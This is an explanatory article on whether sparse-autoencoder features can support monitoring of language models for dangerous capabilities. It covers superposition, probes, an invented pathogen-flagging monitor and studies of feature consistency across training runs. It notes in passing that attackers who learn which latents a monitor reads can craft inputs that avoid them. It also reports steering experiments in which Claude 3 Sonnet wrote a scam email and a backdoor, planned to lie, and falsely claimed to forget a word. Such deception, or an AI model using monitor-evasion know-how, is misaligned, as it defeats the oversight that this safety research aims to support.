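# Whether stable, interpretable features in neural networks can support monitoring for dangerous capabilities

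## What are features, and how would they be used to monitor a model?

A feature is a concept or property that researchers believe a neural network represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of its activity. Many features have meanings that people can name, such as "this text is in French" or "this code has a security hole". Researchers can use a tool called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find candidate features in a trained network without specifying beforehand what to look for. Some researchers hope to use features to build monitors, which are procedures that read a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and raise a flag when a set condition holds. These monitors would watch for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm, such as giving serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

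### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is often several thousand numbers long. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers share a running total called the residual stream. Each component reads from the stream and adds its output back. Researchers looking for abstract concepts often take activations from the residual stream near the middle of the network.

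The individual numbers in the list, the neurons, are hard to read. One neuron may respond strongly to several concepts that have nothing to do with each other, a property that researchers call polysemanticity. Directions work better. Think of the activation as an arrow in a space with one axis per number. In older word-embedding models, the arrow for "king" minus the arrow for "man" plus the arrow for "woman" lands near the arrow for "queen", as if one direction in the space stood for gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. It holds that an activation $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions:

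$$x \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

Here each $w_i$ is the direction for one concept and each $f_i$ is how strongly that concept is present in the current token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Known exceptions include the days of the week, which some models appear to arrange in a circle that no single direction captures.

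A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network could use those to represent more than $n$ concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition. It works because rare features seldom occur together.

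Features in superposition interfere when they are active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with three features represented by arrows in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. If only the first feature is active, at strength 2, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two are both active at strength 2, each reads 1, half its real value. If all three are active at equal strength, the arrows cancel, and no method can distinguish the result from no features being active. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 1.5 would therefore catch a hazardous concept active alone at strength 2 but miss it when an unrelated concept was equally active. Elhage and colleagues also point to the opposite error. Unrelated features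 can overlap positively, so an activation may look similar to past examples of deception for reasons that have nothing to do with deception.

The idea that large language models store concepts this way is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature, and that an SAE can return interpretable directions even when there is no superposition.

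### How a sparse autoencoder works

If each activation $x$ is a weighted sum of directions, a researcher can observe $x$ but not the directions or their strengths. An SAE estimates both. It is a small two-layer network, trained on many activations from one place in the model to reconstruct each activation from a few components out of a very large set.

The first layer, the encoder, turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers:

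$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Each $e_i$ is a learned list of weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The components are called latents, and $z_i$ is the reading of latent $i$. The second layer, the decoder, adds up one direction $d_i$ per latent, scaled by its reading, plus a constant:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

The full set of directions $d_i$ is the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, averaged over the stock of activations:

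$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for activity and so pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$ closes a loophole: without it the SAE could shrink every reading and lengthen every direction to match, which would cut the penalty while leaving the reconstruction as it was. (Counting the active latents would be the more obvious charge. A count does not respond to small changes in the weights, however, so it gives training no slope to follow.)

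The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage. Because it penalizes large activations, it makes them too low even when a concept is clearly present. TopK SAEs avoid this by replacing the penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active. They compute $e_i \cdot x + b_i$ for every latent, keep the $k$ largest values and set the rest to zero. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the commonly reported range for $k$, the sparsity level. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs during training, so that complicated tokens can use more latents than simple ones. After training, it switches to a fixed cut-off. A monitor would need that switch, because otherwise a flag on one user's conversation would depend on which other conversations were in the batch.

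The best-known SAEs come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations, so a monitor built on latents would have no access to the rest, which could be up to 35 percent. In the largest SAE, about 65 percent of the latents never activated over a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that did.

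Templeton and colleagues call these units "features". Calling them that assumes the SAE has found the network's own units, which still needs to be shown. Shi and colleagues therefore use the term "latents". A latent is a component of the SAE, and it may or may not correspond to a feature of the network.

### From latents to labels

A newly trained latent has only a number. To label it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what they have in common. Millions of latents are too many to label by hand, so a language model reads the passages and writes a short description of each latent. This method, called automated interpretability, made the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary searchable.

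Finding a latent for a given concept is then fairly easy. Templeton and colleagues wrote a prompt about the concept and listed the latents most active on it. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were latents for that particular bridge, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, and famous landmarks. The strongest latents on a prompt often concern punctuation or grammar, so the team also used sets of positive and negative examples. They kept the latents active on every positive example and discarded those also active on a negative one.

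Templeton and colleagues tested how well the labels fit four latents with simple meanings. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activating passages for each latent, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations nearly always fit the label. Weak ones fitted less well; the Golden Gate latent, for example, activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. These grades measure specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the latent is active. Sensitivity is whether the latent activates whenever the concept is present, and the team found it harder to measure at scale. This matters for monitoring because poor sensitivity leads to missed hazards, which are harder to notice than the false alarms caused by poor specificity.

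In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue for stricter standards of evidence in interpretability. They add that a good label shows only that the description predicts when the latent activates on new text. It does not show whether the latent plays any part in what the model does. Automatic scores for labels can be high even on random structure.

Researchers test whether a latent has a causal role by forcing it to a high value while the model runs and observing the output. When researchers set a scam-email latent to ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a scam email that it would otherwise have refused to write. This is better evidence than a label, but forcing a latent far beyond its normal range shows what it can do to the model and is weaker evidence of what it does in normal use.

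### Probes

An older way to read a concept from activations is to use a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples. To build one for biological weapons, researchers gather texts about biological weapons and texts on other subjects, record the activation $x$ for each, and fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is high for the first group and low for the second.

Running a probe takes almost the same arithmetic as reading one latent from an SAE with a ReLU encoder, but the weights come from different sources. A person chooses the probe's concept and supplies the examples used to train it, whereas an SAE learns its weights by reconstructing activations from a small number of active latents, which a person labels afterward.

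Templeton and colleagues see two advantages in SAEs over probes. An SAE is trained once, after which finding a latent takes one or a few prompts, whereas each probe may need its own dataset. An SAE can also reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. They also built simple probes from the same handful of examples they had used to find latents, by subtracting the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. They couldn't make sense of the texts that most activated these probes, and most of the probes failed to steer the model. But a handful of examples is a hard test for a probe, and they say the result does not count against probes in general. Barez and colleagues consider probes the more direct instrument when the concept is known beforehand.

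A probe can also mislead. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal essay by one of the founders of this line of research, describes an image classifier in which one layer detects snouts, fur and eyes, and a later layer combines them into a dog-head detector. A probe for dog heads on the earlier layer will succeed, though the network has no such detector there yet. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present and readable, which is enough for some monitors, but not that the network uses it or that the probe's direction is one of the network's own units. Nor does a failed linear probe show that the information is absent, since Shi and colleagues give cases in which a linear probe does badly on a feature that a nonlinear method reads almost perfectly.

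### A feature monitor, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know when a model is drawing on knowledge of how to make pathogens more dangerous. The developer has an SAE for the middle layer and searches its labels and its responses to test prompts. Three latents look right: A for airborne spread, B for evading immunity, and C for growing cultures in a laboratory. (The latents and all the numbers in this example are invented.)

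As the model processes a conversation, the monitor adds up the values of the three latents at each token. The conversation's score is the highest of these sums.

| Token | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "transmissible" | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 5.0 |
| "strain" | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| "please" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This conversation scores 6.7, which is above the developer's threshold of 6.0. To set the threshold, the developer ran the monitor on 10,000 ordinary conversations and accepted a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, so it chose a score that only ten of them exceeded. The developer then ran the monitor on 200 conversations in which biologists deliberately asked for dangerous help, and 160 scored above 6.0. At this threshold, the monitor catches 80 percent of such requests, at least of the kinds the biologists thought to write.

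The example conversation scores above the threshold, so the monitor flags it and passes it to a reviewer, who may be a person or a second, more expensive model. Suppose the service handles a million conversations a day and 20 of them are hazardous. The monitor catches about 16 of the 20 and also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, many of them presumably from students, virologists and novelists. Fewer than two flags in a hundred are correct, which is why a reviewer checks them. A developer who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more of the 20.

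A developer could also weight the latents, or fit a small classifier on top of many of them. Templeton and colleagues did something similar when they used samples of secure and vulnerable code to search for a latent for unsafe code. The amount of computation depends on the encoder. With a ReLU encoder, reading three latents takes three dot products per token, but a TopK encoder has to compute every latent to find the $k$ largest. Barez and colleagues suggest using small dictionaries for live monitoring to reduce computation.

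This monitoring depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the latents will respond to forms of the hazard that were not in the calibration data. The second, which goes further, is that a latent's response to a topic is some evidence of what the model can do with that topic.

### The hope of listing every feature

The original aim was more ambitious than monitoring three chosen latents. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to say that a model will *never* deliberately deceive or manipulate, which no amount of testing can establish. They proposed identifying and listing every feature in a model. A researcher could then check all the units from which the model builds its computations, and begin to argue that certain kinds of mechanism do not exist in it. The list would also help with dangers that nobody had thought to test for. In a network without superposition, listing the features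 would just mean listing the neurons. Superposition prevents this, so they called any method that could recover the full list a "solution to superposition". Olah restated the aim a year later, suggesting that a complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate over that covers, in some sense, all of a model's behaviour, but called the idea vague and highly speculative.

At that point researchers had applied SAEs to language models only at small scale. The Claude 3 Sonnet study, which Anthropic published online in May 2024 and posted to arXiv in May 2026, applied them to a production model. Its dictionaries contained latents directly relevant to safety. One responded to discussions of producing biological weapons. Another responded to software backdoors and, although the SAE was trained only on text, to images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside.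 When the team set this latent to a high value, the model wrote a backdoor that opened a port and sent user input to it. Other latents represented treacherous turns, biding one's time while hiding one's strength, and secrecy. When the team set the secrecy latent to five times its maximum, the model planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user.

One small experiment, on a single prompt, comes close to monitoring. The team asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it falsely agreed. Just before the reply, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the team turned that latent up, the model stated the word and explained that it could not forget it. This is the study's best argument for working without labels, because nobody would have thought to train a probe for "internal conflict" to catch this.

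Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the mere existence of such latents, since a model trained on a wide range of human writing was bound to represent deception and weapons somehow. They distinguished between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". A latent for dangerous AI may become active because the model is explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless. They thought it worth asking instead *when* the latents become active. They stated that they had not shown any of the latents to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

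The researchers thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and they had no estimate of the total. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. An incomplete dictionary of features can still support a monitor for the hazards it covers, but not a claim that a hazard is absent.

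### Two meanings of "across training runs"

All of this concerns one SAE, trained once, on one network. If the latents are to be a lasting basis for monitoring, it matters whether they reappear when someone retrains the SAE on the same network, and whether they reappear when someone retrains the network itself.

In one case, researchers keep the network fixed and train a second SAE on the same activations from a different seed, the number that sets its random starting weights. Any difference between the two dictionaries therefore comes from the method. A latent's stability is how closely it matches a latent from the other run, and according to Barez and colleagues, stability is often poor. This raises the question of identifiability, which is whether the data and the stated assumptions allow only one decomposition, apart from reordering and rescaling. If they allow several, two careful teams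 can study the same model and get different lists of latents.

In the other case, the network itself changes. A developer may train a new network from scratch or train the existing one further, including in the post-training that turns a pretrained network into an assistant or agent. This changes the activations, so a latent could fail to reappear even if SAE training were perfectly repeatable. Olah hoped that many features would be universal, recurring across networks, so that each discovery would give researchers "a stable foothold in the future models". Barez and colleagues find decent support for the weaker claim that separately trained networks arrive at similar algorithms, but less for the claim that their internal representations converge.

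A working monitor would face changes to both the SAE and the network. Teams retrain the SAE when they want a larger dictionary or a better method, and the network changes with each new version of the model. If a team trains a new SAE on a new version and no longer finds its bioweapons latent, it cannot tell from that alone whether the network lost the feature or the new SAE decomposed the activations differently. To find out, the team would have to train several SAEs on each version and see how much the dictionaries vary when the network stays the same.

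## Which kinds of monitoring need features to be reproducible?

Some kinds of monitoring need features to be reproducible, or something close to it, but the simplest kind does not. A team that retrains its SAE and can no longer find its bioweapons latent may therefore have lost a great deal or very little, depending on how it used the latent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed et al., 2025) calls consistency a "prerequisite for the scientific validity and practical utility" of SAE features, where consistency means that independent training runs on the same data, with the same SAE design, arrive at the same dictionary apart from reordering and rescaling. Separate runs often fall well short of this, so most feature monitors would be unsound if all monitoring required it.

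### The argument for consistency

Song and colleagues give three practical reasons for making consistency a research priority, including reproducibility and less labelling work. If every run produces a different dictionary, other teams cannot replicate a finding about a particular feature, and the finding may be an accident of the starting weights. Labelling latents also takes a lot of work, and consistent features would let a team carry its labels over to each new SAE and refine them instead of starting again.

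Finally, reproducibility matters for trust when a company publishes a dictionary and its labels but keeps the training text private. Outsiders then cannot check the labels against the text, but a latent that appears in several runs is more likely to reflect a real pattern in the data than a quirk of one run.

They also argue that many existing techniques, including steering, unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) and ablation (switching a component off), already rely on latents being consistent, without any check that they are. If the latents are unstable, they write, the reliability of these applications suffers severely. This claim is too broad, because a researcher who switches off one latent in one SAE and measures the effect has learned what switching off that latent does, whatever a second SAE would contain. The problem arises, in monitoring as in these applications, when the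 researcher presents the result as a fact about the network's own features.

### Four jobs for a monitor

Developers and auditors might use features for at least four jobs, each with its own requirements.

| Job | What must stay the same | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Flag hazardous use of one frozen model with one frozen SAE | Both sets of weights, the threshold and, roughly, the kinds of input | The monitor misses hazards or raises too many false alarms, often without any visible error |
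| Follow a hazard through training and across model versions | The meaning and scale of the latents, or a reliable way to match old latents to new ones | A change in the SAE looks like a change in the model |
| Certify that a hazardous feature is absent | The answer, across all dictionaries that fit the activations equally well | Another seed might have revealed the feature |
| Let an outside auditor confirm a finding | The finding, when the auditor repeats the work independently | Nobody can tell a developer's mistake from an accident of training |

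**Flagging.** An SAE's weights are fixed once training ends, so the same conversation in the same model always gets the same score. The 80 percent hit rate in the invented pathogen example applies only to that monitor. Because it was measured on 200 cases, the true rate for such conversations is probably within about six percentage points of it, and the developer can narrow this range by collecting more cases. Training a second SAE would not narrow it, because that would create a different monitor with its own hit rate. Engineers likewise test the spam filter they plan to use, without asking whether another training run would have given it the same weights.

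Joshi and colleagues make a related point formally. Different tasks need different degrees of identifiability, and sorting inputs into two classes needs very little. Suppose one method gives a list of readings $z$, and another gives $z' = Mz$, where $M$ mixes the readings in a way that can be undone. A classifier that computes $w \cdot z$ has an exact equivalent for the new readings:

$$w' \cdot z' = w \cdot z, \quad \text{where } w' = (M^{\top})^{-1} w$$

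The two classifiers raise the same alarms even if no single reading in $z'$ means what any reading in $z$ meant. The developer only needs labelled cases to find the new weights. Editing one piece of knowledge is more demanding, because it requires the individual components. (Two real SAEs are not exact remixes of each other, since each loses a different part of the activation, so their hit rates can differ.)

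Even a latent that training has barely shaped can be a useful detector. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on small open models while holding some of the SAEs' weights at or near random values. In one version, the decoder directions stayed fixed at their random starting values. On a test of how well individual latents pick out known concepts, these partly random SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

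Validation must use cases that were not used to choose the latents. Suppose a latent has nothing to do with pathogens but is active somewhere in half of all conversations. The chance that it is active in all of ten hazardous examples and none of ten harmless ones is 1 in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million. A search through 12 million such latents would produce about eleven false matches. Most real latents are active less often, but searching millions of candidates with a few examples is still risky. New labelled cases would expose the false matches. If hazardous examples are too scarce for that, recurrence across seeds offers some extra evidence, which is some reason to want consistency even for flagging.

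Joshi and colleagues argue that a good test result justifies deployment only if it rules out explanations that fit the result but would fail later. They cite SAE-based probes that failed when the inputs changed. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that SAE monitors can fail silently when latents stop tracking a concept on unfamiliar inputs. Comparing training runs with different seeds is a poor check for this, because the runs usually learn from the same text and may share blind spots. The developer needs new labelled cases from live use, including paraphrases, slang and other languages.

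**Tracking a hazard across model versions.** A developer who only wants the alarm to keep working can validate it again for each new version of the model. This involves keeping the labelled conversations, looking for suitable latents in the new SAE, setting a new threshold and measuring the hit rate. Each version then has its own monitor, and comparing their scores doesn't show whether the hazard is growing, because a 6.7 from one monitor and a 3.0 from the next may be on different scales.

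To measure a trend, the developer has to match latents across versions. Suppose the old SAE has one latent for airborne spread, active on 100 test passages. The new SAE has one latent for spread between animals, active on 55 of these passages, and another for spread between people, active on the other 45. Researchers call this feature splitting. A developer who follows only the closest match sees activity fall by almost half and may conclude that the model has lost knowledge, although only the SAE's categories have changed.

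*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that two latents with similar decoder directions may still respond to different inputs, because the encoder determines when a latent is active. A monitor reads the encoder's output, so if the developer matches latents by their decoder directions, they should also compare them on the same labelled cases.

It may sometimes be enough to match regions of activation space instead of individual features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that latents that rarely reappear individually across SAEs trained on the same network can still lie together in a region that does reappear. A developer could track the total activity in such a region but couldn't tell which concept within it was active. Because the network was fixed, the finding doesn't show that the region would survive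 a change to the network.

A single dictionary is not enough to certify that a network lacks a concept. If two dictionaries fit the activations equally well and only one contains a latent for enhancing pathogens, its absence from the other shows little about the network. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, observe that the hope of checking a model by listing all its features seems to presuppose a single, objective decomposition that SAEs can find. When they compared two SAEs, they found interpretable latents in one that had no counterpart in the other. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. The closest counterpart the matching procedure could assign to it in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.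 A developer with only the second SAE might not have known that the network represented this concept.

Even perfect agreement between runs would not prove that a feature is absent, because every run might miss it. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety team that examines the 1,000 latents that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception and declares the model safer, though latents with harmless-looking labels could still contribute to deception. They recommend stating exactly what the search covered, so that "we found none among these components" is not taken to mean "none exists".

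**Outside audits.** If the developer hands over the model, the SAE and the threshold, an auditor can measure the hit rate directly by running new hazardous conversations through them. This is ordinary validation and doesn't require training another SAE. A claim about the model itself, such as that it contains no feature for concealing malware, is harder to check because the developer could have trained ten SAEs and reported only the most reassuring one. To guard against this, the auditor has to train more SAEs independently. If their features disagree with the developer's, low stability makes the disagreement hard to interpret, since separate training runs can produce different features anyway.

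A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers first read the case separately, to avoid groupthink, and then take on independent strands of analysis. That review did not use SAEs, but for claims about features, one strand could be retraining the SAE. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that retraining an SAE five times gave an average match of 93.3 percent. That SAE had only 15 latents, however, so the result is weak evidence about dictionaries with millions.

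Disclosing which latents a monitor uses would help outsiders audit it, but Barez and colleagues point out that attackers who learn this can write inputs that avoid activating those latents. Giving auditors confidential access would reduce this risk, though the public would then have to trust the auditors.

### Can several decompositions be legitimate?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". They see finding features as a search for useful ways to divide that space into categories, which researchers can then divide further. On this view, two runs can divide the space differently without either being wrong.

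*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defends a similar position from the philosophy of science. It questions the assumption that every network has "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these is the only correct level. One explanation can treat a neuron firing as a simple step, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. The paper proposes judging decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Feature splitting then looks less like a failure, because a broad latent for pathogen research and several narrow ones could both be legitimate.

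Their discussion of deception shows that the distinctions that matter depend on the purpose. They imagine three mechanisms that withhold information. One hides a model's ability to write malware from regulators, another protects public figures' home addresses, and a third withholds a diagnosis and sends a user with chest pain to emergency care. A single "concealment" category would cover all three, but a monitor for dangerous capabilities should separate the first from the other two.

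The pluralist view, that several decompositions of a network can be legitimate, is right for flagging, where a developer can choose whichever decomposition catches the most hazards at an acceptable false alarm rate. Certifying that a network lacks a hazardous feature is harder under this view. The claim must hold in every legitimate decomposition, or the developer must restate it as a claim about one dictionary. Trends and audits fall in between, because teams can use different decompositions if they can reliably translate between them.

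Song and colleagues accept that features from a single run are useful for exploration, and that perfect agreement on every feature is hard to achieve with real data. But for claims about causes or safety, they want researchers to define how much stability is enough and then measure it. That demand is reasonable for everything except flagging. It is also hard to meet, because they found that rare features were the least consistent, and dangerous topics are presumably rare in training text.

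### Stable features and features the network uses

A latent can reappear in every run even if the network doesn't use it. For example, two SAEs given the same fixed random decoder directions would match perfectly, but the match would reveal nothing about the network.

A less obvious version of this has affected research on stability. Archetypal SAEs, which use the training data to constrain their directions, had appeared unusually stable. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that the compared runs had started from the same decoder directions, which largely explained their final agreement. *Aligned Training* (2026) also attributes the apparent gain to shared initialization. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind researchers that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, had started from the same seed. They think this probably helped another team match features between neighbouring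 layers. An auditor should therefore check that supposedly independent runs started differently.

Training runs with different starting points can still share errors, because they use the same data and training objective. Joshi and colleagues give the example of data in which sentiment and topic always change together. Even a method guaranteed to find a unique answer cannot separate the two. A latent labelled "sentiment" could then appear in every run while responding partly to topic.

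Stability is still useful evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a normal copy of GPT-2, an older language model, and on a copy with random weights. The SAEs for the random copy had few stable latents, but automatic labels for their latents could still score highly, so stability revealed a problem that the label scores missed. In the normal copy, removing stable latents from the SAE's reconstruction also harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But this harm was averaged over general text, and a latent for a rare hazard might hardly affect that average yet matter a great deal in the few conversations where it is active.

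Researchers have to intervene on a feature to find out whether the network uses it. Barez and colleagues treat this as a separate requirement from stability and propose measuring necessity, the share of performance that disappears when a component is removed. If a model answers 50 of 100 hazardous questions correctly, and 20 after researchers remove a latent, the latent's necessity score is 0.6. They also propose testing whether the component is sufficient on its own and whether removing it affects unrelated abilities. A monitor that flags hazardous requests doesn't need these tests if the latent reliably tracks those requests. But a developer who wants to cite a latent's disappearance as evidence that a model has lost a dangerous ability does need them, because the model may never have relied on that latent.

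## Do repeated training runs find the same features?

Latents vary in how often they reappear across training runs, from almost every run to almost none. When researchers retrain a TopK SAE on the same network from a new seed, the share of latents that reappear ranges from almost zero to about three-quarters, depending on the network, dictionary size and sparsity level. Studies also count reappearance differently, which explains part of this range. Each seed comparison below keeps the network fixed.

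### How researchers match latents

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so latent 512 in one SAE has no special connection to latent 512 in another. To find counterparts, researchers compare decoder directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two directions:

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert d'_j \rVert}$$

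It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Suppose SAE A and SAE B have three latents each, with these similarities (the numbers are invented):

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The simplest method pairs each latent in A with its closest counterpart in B. A1 and A2 both pair with B1, A3 pairs with B3, and the mean similarity is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.75. But letting two latents share a counterpart can hide feature splitting, because A1 and A2 might be two narrower versions of B1.

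One-to-one matching avoids this by using each latent only once and choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity. Here those are A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with a mean similarity of 0.67. Three latents allow only six pairings, but a real dictionary has far too many to check. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. It is still slow for large dictionaries. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, needed eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory to match two SAEs with 131,000 latents each. In practice the simple method usually gives the same answer. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, and the two sets of matched latents overlapped by about 98 percent.

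The choice of summary statistic makes more difference. Researchers can report either the mean similarity or the share of latents that reach a threshold, usually 0.7. With one-to-one matching, only A1 reaches it, so the same two dictionaries have a mean similarity of 0.67 and a matched share of 33 percent. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both figures, along with a stricter count from Paulo and Belrose, who match the latents once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A latent counts as shared only if both matchings pick the same partner and both similarities reach 0.7. The strict count is the most useful for monitoring, because the encoder determines when a latent is active.

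A similarity of 0.7 is a demanding threshold in a space with many dimensions, although it corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations, even the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15. EleutherAI chose 0.7 because it excluded more than 99 percent of the latents on which the encoder and decoder matchings disagreed. Studies should still report the chance level, as *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* argues. In that study's shorter training runs, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries was within 1.5 percent of the level expected from random directions.

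### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, an open model with 160 million parameters. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and processed the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. By the strict count, the two shared 42 percent of their latents. EleutherAI's earlier blog post gave 53 percent for what appears to be the same set-up. On Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30 percent.

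They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35 percent of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42 percent chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1 percent would have appeared in none of the other eight ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). Some latents must therefore be much more reproducible than others. The unmatched share fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew and seemed to be levelling off above zero. Someone pooling runs to list every feature would therefore keep finding latents that the earlier runs lacked.

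Longer training raised the overlap between seeds, while a higher $k$ or a larger dictionary lowered it. The effect of dictionary size complicates monitoring, because developers enlarge dictionaries to find more specific concepts. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. In earlier studies, smaller ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 overlapped by more than 90 percent. The Gemma Scope SAEs all shared one seed, so agreement among them cannot show that training with a different seed would find the same latents.

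Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their 2025 paper, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They use the mean similarity after one-to-one matching, ignoring any difference in sign:

$$\frac{1}{n} \max_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(i,j)} \lvert \cos(d_i, d'_j) \rvert$$

Feature consistency between training runs was about 0.80 for TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M. This figure is for the most consistent of several training settings, each tested with three runs.

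They also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 16 random directions in an eight-dimensional space, mixed them three at a time, and trained SAEs with 16 latents on 50,000 of these mixtures. The TopK SAE's directions matched the true ones with a mean similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard ReLU SAE. In eight dimensions, the closest of 16 random directions to a true feature typically has a similarity between 0.6 and 0.7, so the standard SAE may have done little better than chance. The TopK SAE had ideal conditions, since the team gave it the right number of latents and the right $k$.

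Runs agreed less with one another when the dictionary was the wrong size. With 160 latents for 80 true features, each run recovered the features well (0.95), but agreement was only 0.77 because several latents could represent the same feature equally well. With 80 latents for 800 features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. Nobody knows how many features a real network has, so a developer cannot tell which case applies.

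The 0.80 figure is a mean similarity, while the 30 percent figure is the share of pairs similar enough to count as matched. If 60 percent of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.55, the mean would be 0.79 but the matched share only 60 percent. The choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because most of Paulo and Belrose's unmatched pairs had low similarity, which would also pull down a mean. Song and colleagues' SAEs also had an eighth as many latents, were trained on a much smaller network, and used settings chosen for consistency.

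In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared an SAE trained on five million tokens of activity from Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, with one trained on 500 million. The mean decoder similarity was 0.454, and the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for two-thirds of the latents, but only 2.2 percent of latents passed the strict test. With 50 million tokens instead of five million, 29 percent passed, although reconstruction was already close to its final quality at 25 million. So a good reconstruction score does not show that the features have stopped changing as training data increases.

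In the same study, one latent in a small-data SAE responded to medical topics, particularly cancer and other diseases. Its best counterpart in the large-data SAE, with a middling similarity of between 0.4 and 0.6, responded to mathematical expressions and code. A developer who reused the medical label for that latent would be monitoring the wrong thing. Two of the three example pairs have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. If they did, SAEs with different seeds would probably agree even less.

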